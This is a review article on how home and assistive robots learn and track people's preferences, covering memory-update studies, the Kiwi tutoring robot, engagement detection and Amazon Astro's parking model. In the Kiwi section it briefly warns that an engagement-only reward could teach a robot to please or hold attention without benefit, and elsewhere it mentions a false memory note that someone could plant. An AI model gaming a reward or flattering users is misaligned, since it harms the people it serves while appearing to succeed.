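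None of these tests involved a moving robot. Each household scenario was a written description with four possible actions, so random guessing would have scored about 25%. The simulated users corrected the system whenever it chose wrongly, and the researchers acknowledge that PAHF has no method for handling mistaken or inconsistent feedback. Real owners contradict themselves, and they don't usually reverse all their preferences at once.

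### When an old preference comes back

People also return to old preferences. *AdaHome* (2026), which tests a smart-home assistant, distinguishes a lasting shift (A, A, B, B) from a temporary deviation (A, A, B, A). The two sequences are identical until the fourth request. If the user corrected PAHF at the first B, it would rewrite its note and then need another correction when the user went back to A.

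In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) studied what information a robot loses when it rewrites its memories. The robot had to find household objects in simulated homes where a resident fell ill for ten days, recovered, and later fell ill again. During the illness, for example, a drinking glass was more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. Nobody told the robot about the illness. Some versions of the robot used a language model to revise written notes every night, while others kept the full history of where the robot had seen each object.

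A simple rule that searched the rooms where the robot had seen the object, starting with the most recent, chose the right room first 82.1% of the time, compared with 77.0% and 76.0% for the two versions that relied on notes alone. The difference was clearer when the illness returned. The simple rule's success at finding objects that had changed rooms fell by 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness, but by 31 on the first day of the second. For one of the notes-only versions, it fell by 51 and then 48 points, so that version had kept almost nothing useful from the first illness. This comparison covered only three simulated homes, but the direction was the same for every method that kept the history.

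The notes recorded where things went but not why. A week after the resident recovered, the language models held 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, and none mentioned illness. Wang and Srivastava also told one version the cause. That version correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later revision deleted the cause from the notes.

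PAHF's merging step could lose information in the same way. In one example from *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, a simulated user, Avery, likes herbal tea, or iced tea when thirsty. After Avery switches from herbal tea to coffee, the system retrieves only that Avery's favourite is coffee. The merge may have removed the iced tea preference, or the retrieval step may have left it out because Avery hadn't mentioned being thirsty.

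A robot that keeps everything can have trouble finding the right record. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows one simulated user whose tastes in food drift over 20 tasks. A regularly updated summary worked better for her than searching stored records, mainly because the search often missed relevant ones. TidyBot also did better with a summary than with the raw examples, because the summary's general rules apply to objects the owner never mentioned. A robot could keep the current rule in a note and the dated remarks it is based on in an archive. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since Wang and Srivastava's full history took less than 75 kilobytes a day.

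### From a note to a movement

A robot can remember a preference and still fail to act on it. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected a preference memory to a real robot arm. They told the system how a user liked sandwiches, restarted the program, and then asked for a sandwich without repeating the preference. The system chose all 24 steps correctly. After the user revised the preference in another conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly. These figures measure whether the system gave the arm the right instructions, such as which ingredient to pick up, not whether the arm carried them out.

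In systems like this, notes usually affect only the plan. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a robot whose notes help it interpret a request but cannot directly control its motors. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the policy must handle any preference about how the arm should move.

Li and colleagues released the LIBERO-PeRM benchmark in October 2026 to measure how well policies follow such preferences. Its simulated tasks cover 37 preferences of three kinds. Motion preferences concern the arm's path or speed, skill preferences concern how the robot performs a step, and user profiles affect which object or place it chooses. Software generated about 40,800 demonstrations, some following a preference and some not, and people reviewed them.

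The researchers scored success and satisfaction separately. Success means that the robot completed the task. For satisfaction, each attempt gets a grade of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it met the preference, and a failed task counts as 0. The table shows the results for π0.5, the strongest of the six vision-language-action models they tested, before and after training on demonstrations of the preferences:

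| Kind of preference | Example | Success and satisfaction before training | Success and satisfaction after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Move faster | 97.5% and 24.4% | 90.0% and 85.4% |
| Skill | Pick up the mug by its handle | 100% and 25.0% | 78.9% and 76.7% |
| User profile | Prefers red objects | 19.1% and 19.1% | 86.7% and 85.2% |

Before training, the model completed every task that came with a skill preference but scored 25% for satisfaction, the score it would get if every task earned the lowest passing grade. It was doing the chores but ignoring the preferences, so an owner who checked only whether a mug had reached the table would not have noticed a problem.

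Training helped, but the gains didn't carry over well to new surroundings. When the researchers rearranged the scene and kept the task and preference the same, success fell to 37.5% and satisfaction to 28.4%. Training on a wider variety of layouts helped more than adding demonstrations in the same few layouts, but that variety is hard to arrange in a single kitchen.

Learning new preferences could also damage old skills. A model that learned ordinary tasks first and preferences second completed only 52.3% of the ordinary tasks, while a model that learned both together completed 91.0%. A robot that learns after deployment learns its owner's preferences second, so its maker would need to mix ordinary tasks into each later round of training. But mixing the two also reduced success on tasks with motion preferences from 90.0% to 66.9%.

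The mixed training made the model better at following hints. Some instructions mentioned that the mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch, rather than telling the robot to use the handle. With hints like these, satisfaction was 70.1% for the mixed model and 42.6% for the model trained only on preferences.

Combining preferences was harder. A model that had learned two preferences separately scored 25.0% for success and 25.0% for satisfaction when an instruction contained both preferences. A model that had learned the first preference alone and the two together couldn't infer the second. It completed 37.5% of the tasks and scored zero for satisfaction.

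Li and colleagues also gave the model preferences that contradicted each other. The robot passed if it completed the task and followed either one. Success fell from 73.0% to 66.0% and satisfaction from 63.4% to 47.8%, and the robot didn't consistently favor either preference. When an instruction contained a preference that was incompatible with the task itself, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%.

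A person would probably ask which instruction mattered more. The benchmark doesn't test whether a robot can notice a conflict or ask about it, and it includes no real robots or changing preferences. PAHF can ask questions but has never controlled a robot arm, so neither experiment shows that a robot could both resolve a contradiction and act on the answer.

### Tests with people and real objects

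Owners also reveal preferences through the chores they hand over. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a system that tracks which tasks a person does alone and which they give to the robot. A model that interprets images rates each task on 15 demands, such as bending, reaching overhead and strength. A simple statistical model then estimates how likely the person is to want help with a task that has those demands. The robot multiplies that estimate by a score for how well the task fits what the person is doing, and suggests the tasks with the highest results.

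The researchers tested it on videos of a person doing real chores at home. They arranged three histories, each ending with the same vague request for help with the laundry. When the person had previously asked for help only with things that were high up, the most common suggestion was to take a piece of clothing down from the top of the dryer. When the earlier requests were only for things that required bending, it was to pick up a sock from the floor, and when they were only for heavy things, it was to fetch the detergent.

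With the language model set to reason at length, at least one of the top two suggestions was suitable in 9, 10 and 10 out of 10 trials for the three histories. Generating the suggestions took about a minute, longer than many people would take to pick up the sock themselves. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds and did slightly worse, succeeding in 8, 10 and 7 trials.

PARAssist adapts to changing preferences without corrections because it learns only from the past seven days. If someone hurts their back and starts asking for help with bending, the robot will adjust within a week. It will also forget the pattern a week after they recover, so it has the same weakness as Wang and Srivastava's notes if the injury returns. Aliasghari and Nejat also tried the system on a physical robot at a university reception desk, where members of their research group played the receptionist and the students.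 They have not yet tested it with outside users.

The *EgoAsk* experiment examined when a robot should ask its questions. Eighteen outside users, mostly students, wore smart glasses that shared their view with a robot while they tidied everyday objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. The system identified missing facts about each object and gave each fact two scores from 0 to 2, one for relevance to what the person was doing and one for usefulness in later chores. It multiplied the scores and asked about the fact with the highest result. If someone was drinking from a cup, for instance, it might ask what they usually drank from it.

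Each participant tried three arrangements: volunteering information, answering questions while tidying, and answering questions afterwards. On a seven-point scale, they rated the burden of working out what the robot still needed to know at 4.67 when they had to volunteer everything, and below 3 when the robot asked. Many facts seemed too obvious to mention, and one participant realised only when asked that the robot needed to know what the laptop was for.

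People reported less need to remember what they had done with each object when the questions came during tidying (3.56) than when they came afterwards (5.33). There was weak evidence that questions during tidying interrupted them more. Eleven of the 18 people ranked questions during the task first, five preferred questions afterwards and two preferred no questions. Overall workload was about the same in all three cases. This suggests that PAHF, which asks whenever a request is ambiguous, should also check whether the person is free to answer.

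Participants also wanted to see what the robot had stored. After each answer it said that it had remembered, and one person complained: "What did you remember? I don't know what you remembered." If the robot read the note back, the owner could catch a misunderstanding at once, or a false note that somebody else had planted.

Some evidence suggests that people value being remembered. In *M2HRI* (2026), participants rated robots with long-term memory much higher for awareness of their preferences and somewhat higher for natural conversation. But in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), a study of a text assistant, participants found that remembered preferences worked less well than stating them again. Owners may therefore still want to repeat the preferences they care strongly about.

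None of this shows how accurate a robot's notes would be after a few months in a home. The *EgoAsk* participants each attended one session of about an hour and treated the laboratory's objects as their own. The researchers didn't check whether the stored facts were correct. There was a robot in the room, but it didn't have to fetch anyone's cup.

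## A tutoring robot that adapted to autistic children at home

Several years before PAHF, researchers at the University of Southern California placed a robot in family homes for weeks at a time, where it continued to learn. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes Kiwi, a tabletop robot that played maths games with 17 autistic children aged three to seven, from 14 families. A socially assistive robot like Kiwi helps people through speech and gestures instead of physical work. Its designers gave Kiwi the character of a space explorer who needed a child's help to get home.

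The robot stayed in each home for at least 30 days, and for 41 on average. It ran without an operator, and families could switch it on whenever they liked. The researchers suggested five sessions a week and aimed for at least 20 sessions per child, but the children averaged about 14 sessions in total. A typical session had 13 games.

The robot had ten kinds of game, such as packing a given number of moon rocks or dividing stars equally between two alien pets. It could vary each game's difficulty, from level 1 to level 5, and how much help it gave after a mistake. Suppose a child had to put five energy crystals in a box and put in only three. The robot's mildest hint was to repeat that the box needed five. Stronger hints were to suggest counting aloud or to point out that there were too few crystals, and the strongest was to tell the child to drag in two more. After more than five mistakes,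 the robot moved on to another game.

### Learning from mistakes

Kiwi used reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. Its method, Q-learning, keeps a table estimating the reward for each action in each situation, and revises an entry after every attempt. For difficulty, each game was a situation and each level was an action, so five levels in ten games gave a table of 50 entries. A separate table of 40 entries covered four levels of help in each game.

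The reward for difficulty was simple:

reward = level, if the child made five mistakes or fewer

reward = −level, if the child made more than five

The robot gained 2 points when a child finished level 2 without a mistake, and 3 points when a child finished level 3 with five mistakes. It lost 4 points when a child failed level 4. The robot therefore came to favour the hardest level that a child could usually finish. For example, if a child always finished level 3 but failed level 4 one time in ten, level 4 would average 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 3.2 points, so the robot would choose it over level 3, which would average 3.

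The robot received a higher reward for help when it gave less, plus a bonus of 5 if the child stayed within the limit of five mistakes. The researchers designed this reward so that asking for help would not count too heavily against a child.

Kiwi did not learn its reward formulas. The researchers wrote both by hand and used them for every child. Only the policy changed from home to home, and Kiwi could choose only from levels and hints that the researchers had prepared. Andriella and colleagues note that such fixed task boundaries are common in education and therapy. These boundaries also limit the harm a robot can do while it learns. In this case, the main risk was a game that was too hard or too easy.

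The choice of difficulty took more than 100 games to begin to settle. With 50 entries in the table, the robot needed at least 50 games to try every combination once. Clabaugh and colleagues estimate that a child needed about ten sessions, so a child who completed the average of 14 spent most of them with a robot that was still searching. The right difficulty would also have changed if the child got better at maths during those weeks. The amount of help settled sooner, after 25 to 50 mistakes and requests for help.

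The children's use of the robot varied widely. One played 715 games, while two others played too few for the difficulty to settle. The paper inconsistently lists another child both as a success after 592 games and as a failure after 129. It has no adaptation data for the first two children because the system was unfinished when they received it.

### Gains without a comparison group

Sixteen of the children took a standard maths test at the beginning and end of the robot's stay. On a scale where 100 to 110 is average, they gained 7.0 points in calculation and 7.1 in mathematical reasoning. Both gains were about half a standard deviation, which is large for six weeks.

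The trial had no comparison group. Clabaugh and colleagues explain that autistic children differ so much from one another that researchers usually compare each child with that child's own earlier results. Some of the improvement could have come from the full-time education and therapy all the children were receiving, or from having seen the test before.

Even if the games caused the gains, the adaptation may have contributed little. The researchers report that children improved whether or not the robot had found a suitable level for them. To measure the effect of adaptation, they would have needed a second group playing the same games at levels chosen in a simpler way, such as by a teacher. The researchers also claim long-term retention, but the final test took place at the end of the robot's stay, so it couldn't show what the children remembered later.

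Controlled trials of robots for autistic children are small and mostly about social skills. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled five of them, with 151 children in total. It found a moderate improvement in social and communication skills, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or negative.

### What a good score leaves out

Kiwi's rewards depended on difficulty, mistakes and help, but not on whether a child enjoyed the games or a parent thought maths was the right thing to practise. The researchers interviewed the families every two weeks but did not use their answers in the reward.

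One seven-year-old found even level 5, the hardest level, too easy. The reward function still assigned the maximum of 5 points to every level 5 game the child finished. The same child gave the robot the lowest average score in the study for adaptability and usefulness. More learning wouldn't have helped, because the robot had no harder level to offer.

A child's performance is still a convenient signal, because the robot could measure it in every game without asking questions, and a three-year-old may not be able to explain what would make a game better. But performance is a proxy for several different wishes, and it doesn't always match them. A child who wants an easy game after a bad day, or a parent who cares more about confidence than arithmetic, would disagree with Kiwi's reward, and neither had a way to change it.

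Engagement seems closer to what a child wants, since bored children look away or leave. Clabaugh and colleagues had enough usable video to measure it for seven children, who were engaged 65% of the time on average. Children were less engaged if the robot settled on an easier level for them. The researchers suspect that these children had to sit through many games that were too hard before the robot adjusted. With only seven children, it may also be that those who struggle with maths enjoy it less.

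### Detecting when a child has lost interest

In *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions*, Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020) used about 21 hours of recordings from seven children in the same deployments. One researcher labelled each moment as engaged or disengaged, and two others checked a fifth of the labels. The team trained models to predict the labels from video, sound and game data. Models that used only seven measurements did almost as well as those that used the full set. The seven included the direction of the child's gaze, the number of people nearby and the time since the robot had last spoken.

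The models scored about 90% on AUROC, meaning that if you pick one engaged moment and one disengaged moment at random, the model will give the engaged one the higher score about nine times out of ten. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reported this as 90% accuracy, which is a different measure. A model with this AUROC can still miss many of the moments when a child has lost interest.

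The models missed many disengaged moments. Those trained on other children detected 61% of them, and those trained on the early part of a child's own recordings detected only 45%. In Jain and colleagues' data, children were more engaged at first, so their early recordings contained fewer examples of disengagement, which may explain why the personalised models did worse. One child was engaged 82% of the time in the first tenth of the recordings and 19% in the last. A home robot that learns mainly during its first week could have the same problem if its owners behave differently once the novelty wears off.

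Jain and colleagues found that engagement fell in all seven children, but Clabaugh and colleagues found no trend across sessions. One possible explanation is that only the keener children reached the later sessions, in which case a group average would hide the decline.

Even an imperfect detector could help a robot decide when to win back a child's attention. Periods of disengagement longer than about ten seconds made up 75% of all disengaged time, and a caregiver had to step in during most of them. Jain and colleagues calculated that a robot that acted whenever its estimate of engagement stayed low for three seconds would have responded to 73% of these long periods, but would also have interrupted 15% of the periods when the child was paying attention.

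The researchers made these calculations after the trial and never ran the detector live. It was also hard to collect good data in the homes. Families turned the camera towards the floor during breaks, siblings and neighbours interrupted, and the microphone picked up televisions, pets and lawn mowers.

### Engagement as a goal

A robot could also get its reward from an engagement model. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier robots that combined engagement with learning gains or task performance in one reward function. It points out that such different quantities are hard to combine. Someone has to decide how much weight to give attention relative to learning.

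Rewarding a tutoring robot only for holding a child's attention would be risky. Children in the Kiwi trial were engaged about 70% of the time when the robot had spoken within the past minute, and less than 50% of the time otherwise. A robot with that reward might learn to talk more, whether or not this helped with the maths, just as a system trained on people's approval can learn to please them.

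A more recent home trial shows how far engagement and benefit can diverge. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, studied 40 autistic children aged five to nine who already had a Qrobot, a commercial desktop robot shaped like a penguin. They randomly chose half of the families to keep using it and asked the others to put it away for eight weeks. The table gives the average scores at the start and end:

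| Measure | Kept the robot | Put the robot away |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Social motivation | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Recognising emotions in people's eyes | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Empathy | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |

The children who kept the robot rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use, and most used it daily or almost daily. They became less anxious, but the children without it improved more on every social measure. One boy could answer the robot's questions about emotions, his guardian said, but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

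Parents knew which group they were in, and they filled in three of the four questionnaires behind these figures. The children took the emotion recognition test themselves, and its results were in the same direction. In the group without the robot, 11 of the 18 parents who completed the study also described more shared activities, such as reading and playing outside, so the extra time with their parents may have caused some of the improvement. The trial didn't test adaptation, but it suggests that a robot that adapted to hold a child's attention could succeed at that and still leave the child worse off socially.

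### Asking parents what they want

Some newer robots get part of their goal directly from the family. In *ELLA* (2026), parents chose four words for a storytelling robot to teach their child, and the robot spent about a week in each of ten homes. According to *Introducing M* (2026), it worked there without supervision and generated personalised stories around those words. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) describes another week-long trial, in which families could keep editing the robot's information in an online spreadsheet. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), eight families spent about four days with a robot that gave reminders based on a plan customised for each household.

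*Improving through Interaction* (2026) argues that this kind of control should be normal for socially assistive robots, because developers can't design a separate system for every user. It gives the robot's voice, gestures and task difficulty as examples of what people might choose. Kiwi spent 100 games working out how difficult to make its tasks. A parent could have set a reasonable starting level on the first day and let the robot adjust it from there.

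Choosing target words is customisation, though, so the parent has to know what to ask for, and the child may want something else. These trials lasted days, while Kiwi stayed for weeks, so they give little evidence about whether families would keep their instructions up to date.

### Personalising from a clinical profile

A robot can also start from what professionals know about its user. In *Personalized home-care support for the elderly*, Di Napoli, Ercolano and Rossi (2022) placed a mobile robot with a tablet in the homes of seven patients in Italy. The patients' average age was 72, and their memory problems ranged from complaints with no measurable impairment to Alzheimer's disease. The robot stayed in each home for 11 to 25 days, for a total of 118 days. It reminded patients to take their medicine, checked whether they were having meals, and suggested music, videos and games.

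Neurologists assessed each patient's memory and recorded their daily routine. Psychologists tested each patient for five personality traits, but the profile included only two, neuroticism and openness to experience. Fixed rules then converted these profiles into settings for the robot. For example, it repeated reminders about an untaken medicine every 5 minutes for patients with moderate impairment and low neuroticism, but every 30 minutes for those with no dementia and high neuroticism. It came close to patients who scored high on openness and low on neuroticism, and kept its distance from those with the opposite profile.

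Di Napoli and colleagues chose not to have their robot learn, because the patients had no training with it and would have it only briefly. The robot could still respond to events. For example, if a patient seemed to be in a low mood, it could play music instead of a video and stay further away.

This approach has an advantage over Kiwi because it works from the first day. But a personality test is also a stand-in for preference. Someone can be open to new experiences and still not want a robot beside the armchair. The rules use test scores to set the robot's distance from a person, although the researchers could have asked people how close they wanted it to be.

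Patients rated each day by choosing a sad, neutral or happy face, which the researchers scored from 1 to 3. Five of the seven averaged above 2. The other two, who averaged 1.5 and 1.0, were the most familiar with technology. They had expected to talk to the robot, give it tasks and decide when it moved, but they could do none of these. Their homes were also small, and some of the robot's tasks failed there, so the lack of control may not have been the only reason for their low ratings.

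The participants were a selected group, because the researchers approached 40 people and excluded homes with pets, stairs or too little space. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the personalised settings worked better than standard ones would have. Seven homes are also too few to settle that question. Amazon's study of where its Astro robot should park covered 84 homes, and that was a much simpler choice.

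### Care providers as teachers

A study planned at Georgia Tech will let people teach a robot what they want it to do, rather than have it infer this from test scores or mistakes. Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) announced the design in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* in August 2026 and have no results yet. They will recruit people with no background in robotics or computer science who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours. The participants will teach a pair of robot arms in the Aware Home, a research house at the university.

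A participant teaches the robot a task by dividing it into smaller skills, then demonstrating each one by moving the robot's arms by hand. The robot learns the movements with a method that needs few demonstrations and can adjust when objects are in new positions. The researchers chose this method over a vision-language-action model partly because such models may need lengthy retraining to fit one person's preferences.

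The study has three visits:

- On the first, participants practise dividing up tasks and watch videos of an expert doing the same.
- On the second, they teach new tasks with automated feedback. A language model comments on their plan, and they can watch the robot try what it has learned, either for real or as an augmented-reality preview.
- On the third, they invent their own tasks and teach them with the same feedback.

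The study will compare a group that attends all three visits with one that skips the first. The researchers will measure how much of each task the robot completes, how closely participants' expectations match its performance, and how they rate its usability, their trust in it and the work of teaching it. The group that attends all three visits will get extra practice as well as instruction, so it may be hard to tell which helped. The researchers plan to adjust for the number of visits and demonstrations.

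They also intend to release the recordings, which will cover up to eleven kinds of activity per participant, with six tasks in each. Other researchers could use them to test new learning methods on demonstrations from ordinary people. But nobody will live with these arms between visits, and carers will teach them. They don't plan to measure whether an older person would like how the robot does the job.

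## Amazon's Astro and where to park in 84 homes

Kiwi started from nothing in each home and spent much of its stay searching for the right level. A robot can instead arrive with a model of what people in other homes wanted. Amazon researchers built such a model for Astro, a wheeled robot, shorter than knee height, that can patrol a house and carry small items. Amazon introduced Astro in 2021 at a regular price of $1,449.99 but had shipped it to only a few thousand customers by November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026).

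Astro's Hangout feature sends it away from its charger to wait near people, sometimes for hours. It needs a spot where people can find it but won't trip over it. Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, trained a model to choose such spots, using markings that 84 people made on maps of their own homes. The participants worked for a technology company and had lived with Astro for at least two weeks.

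### A rule that needs no preferences

*Where can I park my robot?* (Glas and Smart, 2024) describes the simple rule that the model had to beat. The rule assumes that people walk along the middle of the free floor and need 45 centimetres to pass the robot comfortably. Astro is about half a metre wide, so it can't park in a gap narrower than 95 centimetres. In a gap of 1.4 metres or more, it can park anywhere, because there will always be room to pass on one side. In gaps between those widths, it can park against a wall but not in the middle, and the rule gives the spots by the wall a low score.

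Glas and Smart tested the rule on maps from 34 Astro users, counting a bad spot as 0, a neutral one as 0.5 and a good one as 1. The spots it chose averaged 0.557, compared with 0.312 for random spots. Choosing the best spot in every room would have averaged only 0.642, because many rooms had no good spot. The rule closed 74% of the gap between random and best choices without using any information about the owners. The researchers picked the 45-centimetre figure by trying ten widths on the same 34 maps, so the rule might do slightly worse in other homes.

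### Learning from the floor plans

Each participant in the 2026 study coloured good and bad parking areas on a floor plan and was asked to mark at least one good area per room where possible. The researchers covered the free floor with a grid of possible positions 25 centimetres apart. This gave 47,618 positions in 728 areas, mostly rooms that the owners had named when they set up the robot. Owners had marked 42% of the positions as bad and 23% as good. The researchers treated the unmarked 35% as neutral, although some owners may not have bothered to colour them.

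The model is a neural network that takes as input a square of the map around each position. The map shows walls, free floor, and "clutter" (anything lower than the ceiling, such as a sofa or a counter). The researchers tried squares from 10 centimetres to 6.4 metres wide, and 3.2 metres worked best. Smaller squares left out useful surroundings, while the largest probably included irrelevant parts of the house.

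For each position, the network estimates the chances that it is bad, neutral or good, then combines them:

score = ½ × chance of neutral + chance of good

Training had two goals. One was to predict the owner's marking at every position. But a model can be roughly right everywhere and still pick the wrong spot in a room, and the chosen spot is the only one the owner sees. The researchers therefore added a penalty for choosing badly within a room:

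room penalty = (owner's score for the best spot − owner's average score for the model's choices)²

The average gives more weight to positions the model scores highly. Suppose an owner rates three positions in a room 1, 0.5 and 0. The model scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, so it ranks the second-best position slightly above the best. At the setting the researchers used for most of the training, the penalty is 0.136. If the model's top two scores are swapped, the best position ranks first and the penalty falls to 0.019, even though each score has changed by only 0.1.

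### A small gain in the chosen spots

The table compares the trained model with the walking-path rule. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Effect size | Result for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the owner's scores across the whole home | 0.55 | Better |
| Owner's score for the chosen spot in each room | 0.22 | Slightly better |
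| Agreement on which rooms have an acceptable spot | Not reported | No significant difference |

The second row matters most to an owner, because much of the improvement in the first row came from positions where the robot would never have parked. The model's chosen spots averaged 0.565, and the highest possible average was about 0.65.

Bryant and colleagues don't explain how they separated the homes used for training from those used for testing. This could affect the results a great deal, because the squares for two neighbouring positions overlap by 92%. A model tested on positions from its training homes would have been trained on almost the same map. The researchers also compared the model's choices only with the markings. They didn't send Astro to the chosen spots and ask the owners what they thought. Glas and Smart warn that people may want something different in daily life from what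 they drew.

To see what the model had learned, the researchers looked for places where it matched the owners better than the rule did. They found three patterns:

- Owners disliked having the robot in hallways, even wide ones. The rule gave some of these hallways mixed scores because there was room to pass, but the model often marked the whole hallway as bad.
- Owners sometimes rejected wide openings and short passages between rooms, which the rule considered safe.
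- Some owners didn't want the robot in dead ends such as nooks, bathrooms and utility areas, although it would have blocked nobody's path there.

All three are plausible preferences that have little to do with whether a person can squeeze past. But the researchers hand-picked them from places where the model did well, so these examples don't show how often it got hallways or bathrooms right.

The map also left out things that affect the choice. An earlier study, *Teaching a Robot Where to Park* (Bryant, Etiene and colleagues, 2023), showed people the same positions on a plain map and in a three-dimensional scan. People were usually stricter with the scan, because they could see that the robot would block a door or a kitchen appliance. For the 2026 study, owners of 46 of the homes labelled doors, stairs, appliances and cabinets. Adding these labels raised the average score of the chosen spots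 from 0.565 to 0.583, with doors helping the most, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

### Taste or floor plan?

Owners differed on where Astro should park. One wanted it "near walls to be out of the way, yet accessible". Another preferred an open area where people could see the robot, and didn't mind it in the middle of the room if there was space to walk.

The model's only input is the map, so it produces the same scores for these two people if their living rooms have the same layout. It learned from all the homes together and doesn't change when an owner moves the robot. Learning from an individual owner would require another component.

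It's also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from taste. Each person marked only their own home, so the owner who likes walls may have a narrow living room and might be happy with open space in a bigger house. Bryant and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate personal preference from features of the home that the maps don't show.

The 2023 study comes closer to separating them, because four people rated the same 1,000 positions in six homes, so differences in layout can't explain their disagreement. Their agreement was between 0.34 and 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the disagreement to subjective differences in how people see and use space. But the same person may also rate a spot differently the second time, and the study didn't measure that. If the differences came from stable tastes, you would expect the same pairs of people to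 agree on both maps and scans, but the researchers found no such pattern. The four were also professional annotators who had never lived with an Astro.

A better test would ask the owner who likes walls to mark the other owner's living room, but Amazon's privacy rules prevent the researchers from showing one customer's map to another.

### What a pooled model offers

A pooled model gives a new owner a reasonable parking spot on the first day, without the owner having to answer any questions. It also contains knowledge that no single home could provide, such as that people dislike robots in wide hallways. Owners who disagree with the robot's choice can already mark areas as out of bounds, and Astro will leave such an area even if someone puts it there. This customisation can keep the robot out of the office, but it can't move the parking spot a bit further from the wall.

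A robot could handle the second request by adding a small personal adjustment to the pooled score:

personal score = pooled score + w × distance from the nearest wall

The weight w starts at zero and changes when the owner moves the robot. The robot needs to learn only this number, so a few corrections might be enough. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a similar division in research on how robots move around people. Reward models learned from recordings work in new places but usually need retraining when a user's preferences change. Some newer methods avoid retraining by adjusting the balance between goals during use.

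The pooled model could also help the robot decide what to ask. Suppose the model estimates that the middle of a living room has a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being bad. Its score is 0.5, the same as for a spot that is certain to be neutral, but the robot would learn much more by asking about the living room. The current system keeps only the score, so it can't use this difference to choose its questions.

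### Astro's attempt to learn from each household

Learning from one home can also make a robot worse. The first version of Hangout recorded where and when each household used Astro, then sent the robot to the room with the most use at that hour. *Developing autonomous behaviors for a consumer robot to be near people* (Lee, Atrash and colleagues, 2023) explains that people used the robot where it was, which added to that room's recorded use. As a result, Astro kept returning to the same one or two rooms, and some customers found it waiting in empty rooms.

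The second version chose rooms at random, with better odds for those that had seen more use:

chance of a room = (1 − ε) × room's share of past use + ε ÷ number of rooms

The number ε sets how much the robot explores. If a household has used Astro eight times in the kitchen, twice in the living room and never in the two bedrooms, and ε is 0.2, Astro picks the kitchen with a 69% chance, the living room with 21% and each bedroom with 5%. If Astro saw nobody in a room, it left and tried another, up to three rooms in total. It also turned to face people.

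Participants lived with each version for at least a week. While they were at home, Astro detected someone 11% of the time with the old version and 18% with the new one, and participants were more satisfied with the new one. But the 12 people recruited were all colleagues working on Astro, and only five provided usable data on the robot's behaviour and six usable feedback. Everyone tried the old version first, and several things changed at once, so it's unclear how much the new way of choosing rooms contributed. Lee and colleagues expected direct corrections, such as telling Astro never to wait in the office, to be the most reliable source of preferences, but didn't test them.

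### When personal data beats the average

Personal data should help most where people differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, tested this idea on the problem of finding lost objects. Nearly everyone keeps a toothbrush in the same room, but a phone charger could be anywhere. Their system, PerSim, mixes two estimates of where an object is:

estimate = α × personal estimate + (1 − α) × average for all homes

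The researchers asked 200 people to rate how fixed a place each of 15 objects has, from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed). Objects that averaged 4.3 or more get an α of 0, so the robot uses only the population average. Those that averaged 3.8 or less get an α of 1. Between those ratings, α falls steadily as the rating rises, so an object rated 4.05 gets an α of 0.5.

The personal estimate comes from a questionnaire on five personality traits, not from anything the owner tells the robot. The researchers trained a language model on the 200 people's answers, then used it to generate two weeks of object movements in simulated homes for 16 personality profiles. The table shows how often each estimate put the right room first in those homes:

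| Kind of object | Population average | Personal estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed place, such as a toothbrush | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Moderately fixed, such as a mug | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| Variable place, such as a charger | 47.8% | 61.0% |

This is the expected pattern, and the gain of 13 points for variable objects is large. But the language model had placed the objects according to the personality profiles. A system given the profile will do well in homes built that way, even if personality matters less in real homes.

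People's judgements were less favourable. The same 200 people compared predictions from the two methods without knowing which was which. Leaving out ties, they preferred the personal version 28.4% of the time for objects with a fixed place and 36.3% for objects whose place varied. So personal data helped more where places varied, but they still usually preferred the average. Li and colleagues also tested the personal estimates against where participants said they kept things, but that test compared only two personality-based methods and left out the average.

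Compared with always using the average, the mixing rule reduced estimated search effort by 7.8%, only slightly more than the 7.3% reduction from always using the personal estimate.

Astro could take the same approach by using the pooled model in hallways, where owners mostly agree, and learning each owner's preference about the middle of the living room. The places an owner moves the robot to are more direct evidence of preference than a personality test, so a robot that learned from them might do better than PerSim, but neither study tested this.

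### Measuring the gain from adaptation

Two experiments would answer most of the open questions. To separate the effects of taste from those of layout, researchers could ask a group of people to mark parking spots in the same set of test houses, then repeat some of the houses a few weeks later. Someone who prefers spots by walls in every house and on both occasions has a taste for them. The 2023 study used floor plans that didn't belong to customers, so privacy rules needn't prevent this.

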